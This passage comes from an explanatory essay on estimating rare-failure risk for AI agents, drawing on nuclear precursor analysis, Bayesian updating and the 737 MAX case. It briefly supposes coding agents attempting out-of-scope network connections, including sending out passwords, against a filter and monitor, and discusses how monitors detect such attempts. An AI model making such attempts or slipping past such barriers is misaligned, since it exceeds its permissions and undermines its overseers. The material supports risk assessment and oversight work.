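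Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993), put the limit in a form that is easier to use: a period without failure supports only about an even chance of another period as long. The result depends on a prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

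(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half. After its first year without a table wipe, C would have about an even chance of another such year, and about a 9% chance of ten more in a row.

The uniform prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs about a working product, because before any use it gives only a 1 in a million chance that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard prior meant to represent ignorance, gives more weight to very low rates and raises the chance of a second clean year to 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred yet. A later section covers priors taken from design analysis.

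### Taking the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose C removes the agent's permission to wipe tables. The assessor is 90% sure that the removal is complete, which would make the rate of wipes zero. If it is incomplete, the assessor makes no claim about the rate. The agent then handles 1 million requests without a wipe. How likely is it to handle another million without one?

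The worst case puts the remaining 10% on a single rate. A high rate would almost certainly have caused a wipe already, so the clean record makes it implausible. A very low rate would rarely cause one in the next million. The most damaging rate is in between, at about 1 in 1.4 million, which gives a 48.7% chance of getting through a million requests. The chance that the next million are clean is then

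[0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487²] / [0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487] = 97.4%

This is much better than the even chance from the uniform prior, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the assessor's 90% confidence in the removal. An assessor who was only 50% sure would get 83%. One who asserted nothing would get zero, however long the clean record, because nothing would rule out a prior concentrated on very high failure rates.

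The answer also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. The worst-case figure is 92.7% for the next 10 million requests and 90% for an unlimited future, which is the confidence the assessor started with. So a million clean requests can support a claim about the next million, but in the worst case they give no extra support to the claim that the agent will never wipe a table.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method so that an assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges, give each a probability, and use a record that includes failures. In the paper's example, the goal is 99% confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act). Under the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. The worst-case version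 keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. It requires 46,861 demands without a failure, about ten times as many.

One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. After that failure, no number of later successes can support the claim if the middle range extends above about 1 in 4,600, because the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs can then put the rate above what the claim allows.

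Companies often fix a fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing.

*The Role of Informative Priors* disagrees with the whole approach. It argues that candid estimates are better than conservative ones and that cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. Suppose C must choose between its present agent, with 10 million incident-free requests, and a new one with 100,000. By the rule of three, the new agent's upper bound is 100 times as high, only because it has handled fewer requests. Anyone who compared agents by their upper bounds would nearly always keep the older one, even if its design were worse. An assessor can use the upper bound to decide whether the evidence is enough to permit a release, but needs a best estimate,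 with a range that reflects the uncertainty, to compare systems or add their risks together.

### When the bound does not apply

The rule of three assumes that the system and its kind of use stay the same, that trials are independent, and that someone would notice every failure. AI deployments often violate all four assumptions.

The Shuttle changed during its life. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank to comply with a workplace-safety directive, and the total risk of losing a crew rose unexpectedly by about 80%. The clean flights before the change were not a fair sample of the flights after it. A company that rents its model from a developer can go through several such changes a year. If C has had 10 million clean requests but installed its present model 100,000 requests ago, the bound for that model is 3 in 100,000. C can use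 the older record only if it has separate evidence, such as replayed conversations, that the new model is no worse.

Challenger also launched in much colder weather than earlier flights, so their record was weak evidence about its safety. The equivalent for C might be account merges. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 requests is a merge, and C has had 3 million clean requests. The bound over all requests is 1 in a million, but only 3,000 of those requests were merges, so the bound per merge is 1 in 1,000. If C then buys a competitor and merges rise to a tenth of all requests, the hazard could be as high as 1 in 10,000 per request, a hundred times the old bound. For a new tool, such as refunds, *n* is zero, so there is no bound.

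When a single fault can affect many requests, there are far fewer independent trials than requests. Suppose C changes the agent's instructions every week, and each set of instructions either causes table wipes all week or causes none. A year without wipes then contains 52 trials rather than 10 million, and up to 5.6% of future weeks could have wipes. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

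The upper bound depends equally on the probability *r* that an incident is reported, and becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). Somebody at C would surely notice a missing table, but if the agent sometimes reads one customer's file while working for another, neither customer can see it happen. If nobody reads the logs, *r* for these intrusions is close to zero and a clean record gives no useful bound. C could have staff read a random sample of the logs. If they checked 3,000 carefully and found no intrusions, the bound would be 1 in 1,000 requests, even though the agent had handled 10 million, and would still allow 10,000 intrusions a year.

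### Disasters that leave no observers

Some events would kill the people who might have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of the risk of human extinction. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 2 chance of happening over some period, and observers have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Only 1 in 11 of the histories with observers left at the end would include the catastrophe. Survivors who estimated the risk from how rarely such events appear in their past would therefore put it far too low. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, any observers would see a record without one, however high the risk had been.

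The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias, because survival is evidence. If an unsurvivable catastrophe had a 50% chance, observers would still be here half of the time, and if it had a 1% chance, they would be here 99% of the time. Their presence therefore favours the lower figure by about two to one, just as an ordinary clean record would. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as something they have learned or as given from the start. Thomas's view is more natural for an assessor who already updates on other evidence, but one clean history is still limited evidence because it is only one trial.

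Ordinary incident data can have a real survivorship bias, because the assessor would be there whether or not the companies survived. Suppose 100 companies run database agents, and each has a 5% chance per year of an incident that destroys its records and puts it out of business. After three years about 86 companies are left, none of which has had such an incident. An assessor who surveys only those 86 will count 258 incident-free company-years and calculate an upper bound of 1.2% a year, less than a quarter of the true rate. To avoid this, the assessor should start from a list of companies that were running agents three years ago and find out what happened to the missing 14.

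## Using near misses and precursors

After a year of 10 million requests without a wiped table, C can rule out only rates above about three wipes a year. C's logs may contain better evidence. Perhaps the agent tried to wipe a table six times and the permission check stopped every attempt, or the check was off for a weekend when the agent happened not to try. Safety engineers call such events *precursors*, meaning parts of a path to harm that occurred without the rest. Near misses are precursors, and so are broken barriers that nothing tested. Precursors are more common than the harm itself, so an assessor can count them and calculate how often they would lead to it.

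### How the US nuclear regulator scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces it to a review of WASH-1400, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. In 1978 the reviewers recommended analysing precursors as they occurred, and the programme began the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

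The harm in question is damage to the reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts work roughly as follows:

1. Screen the event reports that plants must file by law, and discard the roughly 85% that meet none of the criteria for a potential precursor.
2. Take the plant's risk model, which consists of fault trees and event trees, and set whatever failed in the real event to failed.
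3. Give the remaining barriers their usual chances of failing, and calculate the probability of core damage.
4. Add any steps the crew could have taken to recover, and recalculate.

In the third step, analysts treat a barrier that worked as one that might have failed. If they treated its success as certain, every event that ended safely would score zero.

The score depends on the type of event. If something went wrong that the barriers had to handle, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the chance of core damage given that event. If a barrier was broken but no event required it, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over the time it was broken. For example, the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) gives an increase of 3 in a million for a relief valve at the South Texas Project that failed to open from its control-room switch in October 2024. An event generally counts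 as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Analysts also look for failures that overlapped. A backup generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken all month. If another generator was out for maintenance on five of those days, the plant would have been much more exposed on those days than on the rest.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

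On 24 September 1977, the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at only 9% power when a false signal cut off the water to one of its two steam generators. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* reports that a relief valve then opened and closed nine times before sticking open, which let cooling water escape. About 25 minutes later, an operator realised the valve was open and stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

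The operators had also interfered with the emergency cooling pumps. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, they apparently relied on a rising water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The level was misleading because the reactor was losing water.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators again cut back the emergency cooling, but this time nobody closed the block valve early enough to save the core.

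A congressman then asked how likely these events would have seemed beforehand. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, sent him an analysis by three of its fellows. They estimated how often a reactor of this type would reach the point where the two events diverged:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Loss of the main water supply to the steam generators | 3 per reactor-year |
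| Relief valve sticks open | 0.03 |
| Nobody had already shut the valve off | 0.5 |
| Operators interrupt the emergency cooling | 0.027 |
| All four | 0.0012 per reactor-year |

The analysts gave the Davis-Besse crew a 0.001 chance of failing to close the block valve in time. They gave the Three Mile Island crew a 0.125 chance of failing because it had more heat to remove and less time. The estimated frequencies were about 1 in 800 reactor-years for the Davis-Besse sequence and 1 in 6,600 for the Three Mile Island sequence.

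The figure of 0.027 is 0.3 cubed, which assumes that three people would each have to make the same mistake independently. The fellows acknowledged that this assumption was doubtful, because a shift supervisor might decide alone and the written procedure called for interrupting the cooling. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. If one person's judgement decides both operator steps, the estimate for Three Mile Island rises 44-fold, to about 1 in 150 reactor-years. When the French power company Électricité de France linked the events through operator errors, its estimate rose even more, from about 3 in 10 million to as high as 6 in 1,000.

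The fellows also tried placing Davis-Besse on the original WASH-1400 trees, which described another manufacturer's reactors. In a Babcock & Wilcox plant, the relief valve opened whenever the main water supply failed, but the trees left this out. On those trees, the Davis-Besse event followed a path that did not end in a core melt, so an analyst using them would have dismissed the event. When a precursor does not fit the tree, the assessor should correct the tree before calculating a score.

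The NRC now scores the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, just enough to count as significant. A 1978 event at Rancho Seco, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, scores 3 in 10. A ranking by score would put Davis-Besse far down the list, even though it had already shown how operators could misread the pressuriser. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but the President's Commission found that, before the 1979 accident, utilities received no information on the correct operator actions.

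### Adding up the scores

Analysts can estimate the rate of core damage by adding the precursors' scores and dividing by the reactor-years of operation. Sattison reports 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, drawn from about 19,400 event reports, and an estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 there were 58 precursors, nearly twice as many per calendar year, but the estimated rate was 14 times lower. Counting precursors without scoring them would not have shown this fall, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

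A few events usually make up most of the total risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk. In 2024, plants filed 165 reports. Analysts examined 24 of those events and found nine precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection.

### Forty blocked actions

A fourth fictional company, D, runs coding agents that should connect only to systems named in their task. A network filter is meant to block other connections, and a monitor is meant to cut off any that the filter misses. D estimates from tests that the filter misses 1 out-of-scope connection in 20 and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the rest, so such an attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of passing both.

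In one quarter, D's agents make 200,000 runs and the barriers stop 40 out-of-scope connections. The expected number of incidents is

40 × 1/200 = 0.2

In Bouke's terms, the 40 attempts measure *a* and the 1 in 200 is *b*. Dividing 0.2 (40 × 1/200) by the number of runs gives a hazard of 1 in a million per run.

With 0.2 incidents expected per quarter, D has an 82% chance of a quarter without incidents. If the barriers were five times weaker, the expected number would be 1, and the chance of a quarter without incidents would still be 37%. D would need 15 such quarters in a row, nearly four years, to cast doubt on the estimate of 0.2 at the 5% level.

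The blocked attempts are more informative than the absence of incidents, which alone gives an upper bound of 3 incidents per quarter by the rule of three. A count of 40 blocked attempts has a 95% range of about 29 to 54, so if the escape rate of 1 in 200 is right, the expected number of incidents is between 0.14 and 0.27. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the escape rate. D could test it by sending simulated out-of-scope connections through copies of both barriers, but would need about 600 with no escapes to support a rate below 1 in 200.

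D can partly check the figure against its own records. Suppose the filter stopped 38 of the connections and the monitor stopped the other 2. Those 2 were near misses. Under the NRC's method, D would treat the filter as failed and score each near miss at 1 in 10, which also gives 0.2. Adding the two results to get 0.4 would count the same path twice. If the monitor had instead stopped 10 of the 40, the filter would be missing about a quarter of attempts, five times as many as D thought.

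A broken barrier needs its own entry, even if nothing was attempted while it was down. Suppose the filter was also off for 3 of the quarter's 90 days, and no agent attempted anything on those days. D's usual rate implies an expected 1.3 attempts in three days, each with a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the monitor. Those days therefore add about 0.13 expected incidents, more than half of what the 40 blocked attempts add.

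The 40 attempts may also not be independent. If one agent made them all by retrying the same forbidden address, and the barriers treat that address the same way each time, D has had one trial instead of 40, and the expected number of incidents is 0.005.

### Minor events with other causes

Precursors help predict serious harm only if they can lead to it. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had treated improving personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, whereas explosions result from problems such as overfilled vessels and faulty instruments. BP could reduce falls and cuts without making an explosion less likely.

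Many safety programmes relied on a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, published in 1931. He claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Critics such as the safety specialist Fred Manuele dispute that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion. They also point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records.

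A fixed ratio would be just as misleading for D. Suppose 39 of its 40 blocked connections were attempts to download a software library from an unapproved site and the other was an attempt to send out passwords. A better list of approved libraries might cut next quarter's count to 1, but it would not affect the password path, which matters most. D should therefore group precursors by path and estimate each group's chance of harm separately.

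Organisations may also overlook unfamiliar precursors. Georgetown McDonough School of Business describes a study which found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. They may have missed the lessons of other near misses. Unfamiliar categories could matter more for an AI developer, whose agents keep gaining new tools.

### Mistaking luck for safety

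People who hear about a near miss may conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this by giving two groups the same failure data, with an extra paragraph about near misses for one group. The group that read about near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the calculated risk is unchanged.

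A good outcome usually provides very little information about the barrier. If C's reviewer missed 4 of 20 wrong deletions in a test, the estimated miss rate is 20%, and one more catch lowers it only to 19%. It may be much more important that a wrong deletion reached the reviewer, especially if C had expected that to happen once a year and it has now happened three times in a month.

How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The log entry "blocked, no impact" encourages the first interpretation. C could instead record that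 the deletion passed the permission check and had a 1 in 5 chance of passing the reviewer.

### Better detection can look like greater danger

Near-miss counts may rise only because people are noticing more near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. A manager who punished teams for rising counts would discourage them from recognising near misses, which the counts depend on to be useful.

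A count of near misses can rise because monitoring improved, even if the agents' behaviour did not change. Suppose agents attempt 80 out-of-scope actions every quarter and a monitor detects half of them. If a new monitor detects them all, the count rises from 40 to 80. To separate changes in detection from changes in behaviour, a developer can plant known out-of-scope actions in the traffic and measure how many the monitor flags, or run the old and new monitors on the same logs. Planted actions measure detection only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the developer thought to include.

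Changes in definition also change the count. The NRC's programme found 63 precursors in 1987 and 32 in 1988, but the 1988 figure includes only events that scored above 1 in a million. Only 33 of the 1987 events scored that high, so most of the drop came from the change in definition. Because the criteria and risk models changed so often, Sattison advises against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports.

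### What an AI developer needs to log

To use precursors in this way, a developer needs the following records:

- **Every out-of-scope attempt,** whether blocked or completed, with its target and a run identifier so that analysts can group retries.
- **The path through the barriers,** including which ones the attempt passed, which one stopped it, and whether the others were working.
- **Barrier outages,** including those during which nothing happened.
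- **The likely harm** if the action had taken effect.
- **Total exposure,** in the same unit as the attempts and including uneventful runs.
- **Versions** of the model, its instructions, the monitor and the definition of "out of scope".

Nuclear plants had an advantage in gathering reports because reporting was already compulsory and NRC inspectors worked on site. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. For AI, much of the information may depend on staff who volunteer it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that people may not report directly to a regulator that could fine them, so it suggests keeping systems for learning separate from those for accountability. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

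Assessors can rarely make this calculation from published figures on AI agents, because most of the evaluations in Bouke's audit did not separate blocked attempts from successful ones. If D reported only that it had blocked 40 actions, an outside assessor would also need the number of runs and the strength of the barriers. Even if the assessor knew the 1 in 200 figure for the barriers, the hazard would be 1 in 10,000 per run if D had made 2,000 runs, and 1 in 10 million if it had made 2 million.

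## Combining both kinds of evidence in one estimate

The structural estimate and the incident record for the same system often differ. A fifth fictional company, E, has built an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, one invoice per run. The design analysis puts the hazard at about one wrongful payment in 10,000 runs, but a pilot of 10,000 runs produced none. E plans to run the agent a million times a month and needs to know whether to expect 100 wrongful payments a month, none, or something in between.

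The standard way to combine the two is to turn the structural estimate into a prior and then update it with the record.

### The gamma-Poisson update

Statisticians usually use a gamma distribution as the prior for the rate of a rare event. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and an exposure weight *b*, and its mean is *a*/*b*. E measures *b* in runs and uses *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5,000, which gives a mean of 1 in 10,000.

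If *λ* is the rate per run, the prior probability of each value of *λ* is proportional to *λ*^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*bλ*). If incidents are independent and the rate is constant, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of *k* incidents in *T* runs is proportional to *λ*^*k* × e^(−*Tλ*). Multiplying the two gives

*λ*^(*a* + *k* − 1) × e^(−(*b* + *T*)*λ*)

This is another gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *k* and exposure weight *b* + *T*. The update therefore takes two additions and a division:

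new mean = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

After the pilot, which produced no wrongful payments, E's mean is 0.5/15,000, or 3.3 in 100,000. At a million runs a month, that is an average of about 33 wrongful payments a month. If the pilot had produced one wrongful payment, the mean would have been 1.5/15,000, or 1 in 10,000, the same as before the pilot.

The new mean is a weighted average of the structural estimate and the observed rate. The structural estimate has weight *b*/(*b* + *T*), which is one third for E.

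### Choosing *a* and *b*

Experts rarely think in gamma distributions, but they can give a range. The assessor asks for a low figure that the true rate has only a 5% chance of being below, and a high figure that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The ratio of the two determines *a*, and the high figure then determines *b*:

| *a* | High figure ÷ low figure | *b* × high figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 980 | 1.9 |
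| 1 | 58 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 13 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 15.7 |

E's engineers gave a range from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 2,600. The top of the range is about 960 times the bottom, so *a* is 0.5, and *b* is 1.92 × 2,600, or about 5,000.

An expert's best guess can be well below the mean of the distribution that fits their range, so the assessor should not use it as the mean. If an expert says "1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten", a gamma distribution fitted to that range has an *a* of about 0.8 and a mean of about 3 in 10,000. The mean is higher than the best guess because the high rates in the range raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.

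The assessor can check the expert's answer by also asking how many clean runs it would take to halve their estimate. This number should match *b*, because the mean halves after *b* clean runs. If E's engineers had said 50,000 instead of 5,000, their range would be much too wide for their actual confidence, and they would need to settle on either the range or the number of runs before seeing the pilot results.

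### Incidents that nobody noticed

The calculation so far assumes that E would have noticed every wrongful payment. If the reporting probability is *r*, the clean runs count for less:

new mean = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *rT*)

Suppose suppliers rarely return an overpayment and E's accounts team would catch only a fifth of wrongful payments. The pilot then counts as 2,000 fully observed runs, and the mean is 0.5/7,000, or 7.1 in 100,000. E should expect 71 wrongful payments a month, of which its staff would notice only about 14.

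The correction for late and missing reports should reduce the exposure and leave the count unchanged. For example, Company C has an agent that deletes customer records. Its fault tree gave a range of about 3 to 130 wrong deletions a year, which corresponds to an *a* of 1.1 and a *b* of about 245,000 requests. Its file contains 8 confirmed wrong deletions from 10 million requests, which is probably about 40% of the true total. The effective exposure is therefore 4 million requests, and the mean is 9.1/4,245,000, or 21 deletions a year, with a 90% range of 11 to 34. Scaling the count up to 20 and using all 10 million requests gives nearly the same mean but a range of only 14 to 28. That range is too narrow because it treats 20 deletions as observed when C has confirmed only 8.

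### A system that has changed

Now suppose that E would notice everything, but replaced the model after the pilot. The old runs still say something about the new system, because the barriers and the invoices are the same. E can give each old run a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

new mean = (*a* + *wk*) / (*b* + *wT*)

If ten old runs count as one new run, the mean is 0.5/6,000, or 8.3 in 100,000, and E should expect 83 wrongful payments a month.

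| | Effective clean runs | Expected incidents per million runs | 90% range | Chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 0 | 100 | 0.4 to 384 | 32% |
| Clean pilot, full detection, same system | 10,000 | 33 | 0.1 to 128 | 8% |
| A fifth of incidents noticed | 2,000 | 71 | 0.3 to 274 | 24% |
| Old runs count for a tenth | 1,000 | 83 | 0.3 to 320 | 27% |

The assessor can sometimes get *w* from tests. If replayed invoices show that the new model errs three times as often as the old one, and the barriers catch its errors equally well, then 10,000 clean runs of the old system count as about 3,300 clean runs of the new one. Usually *w* is a judgement, and the assessor should try several values. For E, a weight of a half gives 50 incidents a month and a weight of zero gives 100.

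The formula also discounts old incidents, which is harder to justify. If the old agent once paid a fraudster who had copied a supplier's letterhead, the same fraud may still work on the new model. The assessor should count the incident in full unless there is evidence that replacing the model removed its cause.

### A flaw that may or may not exist

The gamma prior suits a hazard that certainly exists but occurs at an unknown rate. Other hazards are more like a bug that the system may or may not have. E's engineers think there is a 20% chance that the agent pays foreign-currency invoices twice under some conditions. If the flaw exists, it would cause a double payment once in 10,000 runs on E's normal mix of invoices.

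A system with the flaw has an e^(−1), or 37%, chance of getting through 10,000 runs without an incident. A system without it is certain to. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the flaw exists after a clean pilot is

(0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 1) = 8.4%

But suppose the pilot included only domestic suppliers. The trigger was never present, so an agent with the flaw would also have been certain to finish the pilot without an incident:

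(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 20%

The pilot gave E no evidence about this flaw, and neither would a pilot of 10 million domestic invoices. A clean record is evidence against a hazard only to the extent that the hazard would have made a clean record less likely. If the pilot had included foreign invoices at a tenth of their normal frequency, the chance would have fallen only to 18.4%.

Putting *T* = 10,000 into the gamma-Poisson formula would have hidden this, because the formula assumes the pilot runs were like future runs. E should estimate the two hazards separately and add them. If the original 1 in 10,000 did not include the currency flaw, the forecast is 53 incidents a month, with 33 from the paths the pilot exercised and 20 from the flaw (a 20% chance of about 100).

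Testing the trigger directly takes far fewer runs than waiting for it to appear in ordinary traffic. If 1 invoice in 100 is in a foreign currency, the flaw, if it exists, would cause a double payment on 1 in 100 of those. After 300 foreign test invoices without a double payment, the chance that the flaw exists drops from 20% to 1.2%. The same drop would take 30,000 clean runs on ordinary traffic.

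### How much weight the structural estimate deserves

With so few runs, E's forecast depends heavily on *b*. The table shows four priors with the same mean of 1 in 10,000, updated first with the clean pilot and then with a hypothetical first week of 250,000 runs and 12 incidents.

| *a* | *b* | Monthly forecast after the pilot | Monthly forecast after the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9 | 46 |
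| 0.5 | 5,000 | 33 | 47 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 67 | 50 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 91 | 61 |

A critic could fairly object that the forecast after the pilot is mostly an opinion, since anyone who wants a low number can choose a small *b*. To answer this objection, the assessor should base *b* on the past accuracy of the method behind the estimate. The simulations by Williams and colleagues had a median error of 1.5-fold. That would justify an *a* of about 3 if the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, but *a* should be lower in practice because one forecast was 21 times too low. For extrapolations like those of Jones and colleagues, which had an average error of about fiftyfold, *a* should be well below 1. If a method's estimates tend to be too low, as when a fault tree omits paths, the assessor should also raise the mean.

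An assessor who can't justify a full prior can use conservative priors or the rule of three instead. For E, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 incidents a month.

More data brings the forecasts together, as the last column shows, and running the agent for a week at a tenth of the planned volume would do more to settle the value of *b* than a month of argument. More data doesn't resolve a disagreement about detection, though. If E notices only a fifth of its incidents, the 12 it recorded in the first week imply 219 a month under its own prior instead of 47, and the gap between those forecasts will not close without an audit, however long the agent runs.

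### Using the same evidence twice

Updating is valid only if the prior leaves out the record the assessor is about to add. Suppose E's engineers knew that the pilot had gone well and had already lowered their estimate by as much as adding its 10,000 runs would. Adding the pilot again gives 0.5/25,000, or 20 incidents a month instead of 33. The error is easy to make because an expert who has heard about the pilot can't easily say what they would have thought without it.

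A wrongful payment may be counted twice if an expert raises an estimate after reading about it in the news and the assessor then counts it as an incident. A test result can also be counted twice. If E estimated its approval step's miss rate from the pilot's logs, the prior already includes some of the pilot's data.

The simplest safeguard is to fix *a* and *b* in writing before the pilot begins. If the pilot has already begun, the assessor can choose a cut-off date, build the prior from everything in the record before it, and count only the incidents and runs after it.

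### Reporting a mean or a range

E's mean after the clean pilot is 33 incidents a month, but the median is only 15, and the 90% range runs from about 0.1 to 128. The distribution is so lopsided that a completely clean month has a 12% chance:

chance of no incidents in *M* runs = [(*b* + *T*) / (*b* + *T* + *M*)]^*a* = (15,000/1,015,000)^0.5 = 12%

If E knew the rate was exactly 33 in a million, a clean month would be practically impossible. Anyone who treated the mean as the known rate would therefore draw too strong a conclusion from a clean first month.

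E should still use the mean to set its budget. If each wrongful payment costs $2,000, that means setting aside $66,000 a month, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a yes-or-no decision, E needs the chance that the true rate exceeds its limit. If that limit is an average of 100 incidents a month, the chance is 8% after the clean pilot, or 27% if the old runs count for a tenth.

For the currency flaw, the mean alone would mislead. The expected number of double payments is 20 a month, but the actual number will be either zero or about 100. E should report both outcomes with their probabilities.

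None of these ranges includes uncertainty about *r* or *w*, so an assessor should show the results for several values of each, as in the table for E's pilot, instead of quoting a single range.

### The Boeing 737 MAX after one crash

In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to make a decision of this kind with one crash on record. Lion Air flight 610 had crashed in Indonesia in October, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. In November the FAA had issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and Boeing had begun work on a software fix.

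The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the FAA's risk method, which multiplies the fleet's remaining flight hours by the failure rate, the conditional probability that a failure leads to an unsafe outcome, and the severity. This calculation follows much the same chain as C's fault tree. The FAA knew from the crash which path to analyse, so its assessment drew on both kinds of evidence, though it did not formally update a prior.

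The result, dated 3 December, was a forecast of 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths if nobody fixed the software. These exact figures come from The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the forecast covered 30 years and an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, allowed for the emergency directive, and assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Sources differ on the fleet's lifetime, and some put it as high as 45 years.

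The committee described this as one fatal crash every two years, but that is the average for a fleet that did not yet exist. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying, as Koenig reported for the Associated Press. The forecast implies about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years (15.4 in 4,800 × 30), or one every 24 years for the 387 aircraft delivered by March 2019. Allowing for the fleet's gradual growth would make the rate somewhat higher.

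The FAA expected the fix by July 2019, so its decision depended on the risk over the next seven months. At the forecast rate, 387 aircraft flying for seven months had about a 2.4% chance of another such crash.

The crash record suggested a higher rate than the FAA's forecast of one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The aircraft had entered service in May 2017, and by December 2018 the fleet had flown fewer than 400 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash by then was only about 4%. Suppose the FAA had treated its forecast as a prior with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4,700 aircraft-years, and that the forecast did not already include the Lion Air crash. Adding one crash in 400 aircraft-years gives a rate of 1.5/5,100, or about one crash per 3,400 aircraft-years, and raises the chance of another crash before July to about 6%. With a fifth of the prior weight (*a* = 0.1), that chance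 would be about 16%, and the crash record alone implies 43%.

There was little evidence for counting flying before the directive at only a tenth, which would make the chance about 3%. The FAA could have argued for a discount on the grounds that the directive had changed the system, since pilots now knew what to do. But in written answers to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the human-factors specialist Mica Endsley pointed out that the directive did not mention MCAS by name or require training on it, and that the warnings pilots would see differed from those in the procedure it prescribed.

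The figure of 1 pilot in 100 was also doubtful. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, while the FAA assumes four seconds in its guidance. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. If 1 pilot in 10 would have failed, the forecast would have been 154 crashes over the fleet's life, with 0.24 expected before July.

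The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying. Its rules require at least an airworthiness directive when a fleet's forecast exceeds 0.02 crashes, and the MAX's forecast was 770 times that, according to The Columbian. But the FAA had already issued a directive, and Aerospace America reported that the agency believed it was sufficient. An FAA spokesman also objected that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach, according to a story ProgramBusiness reposted as *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

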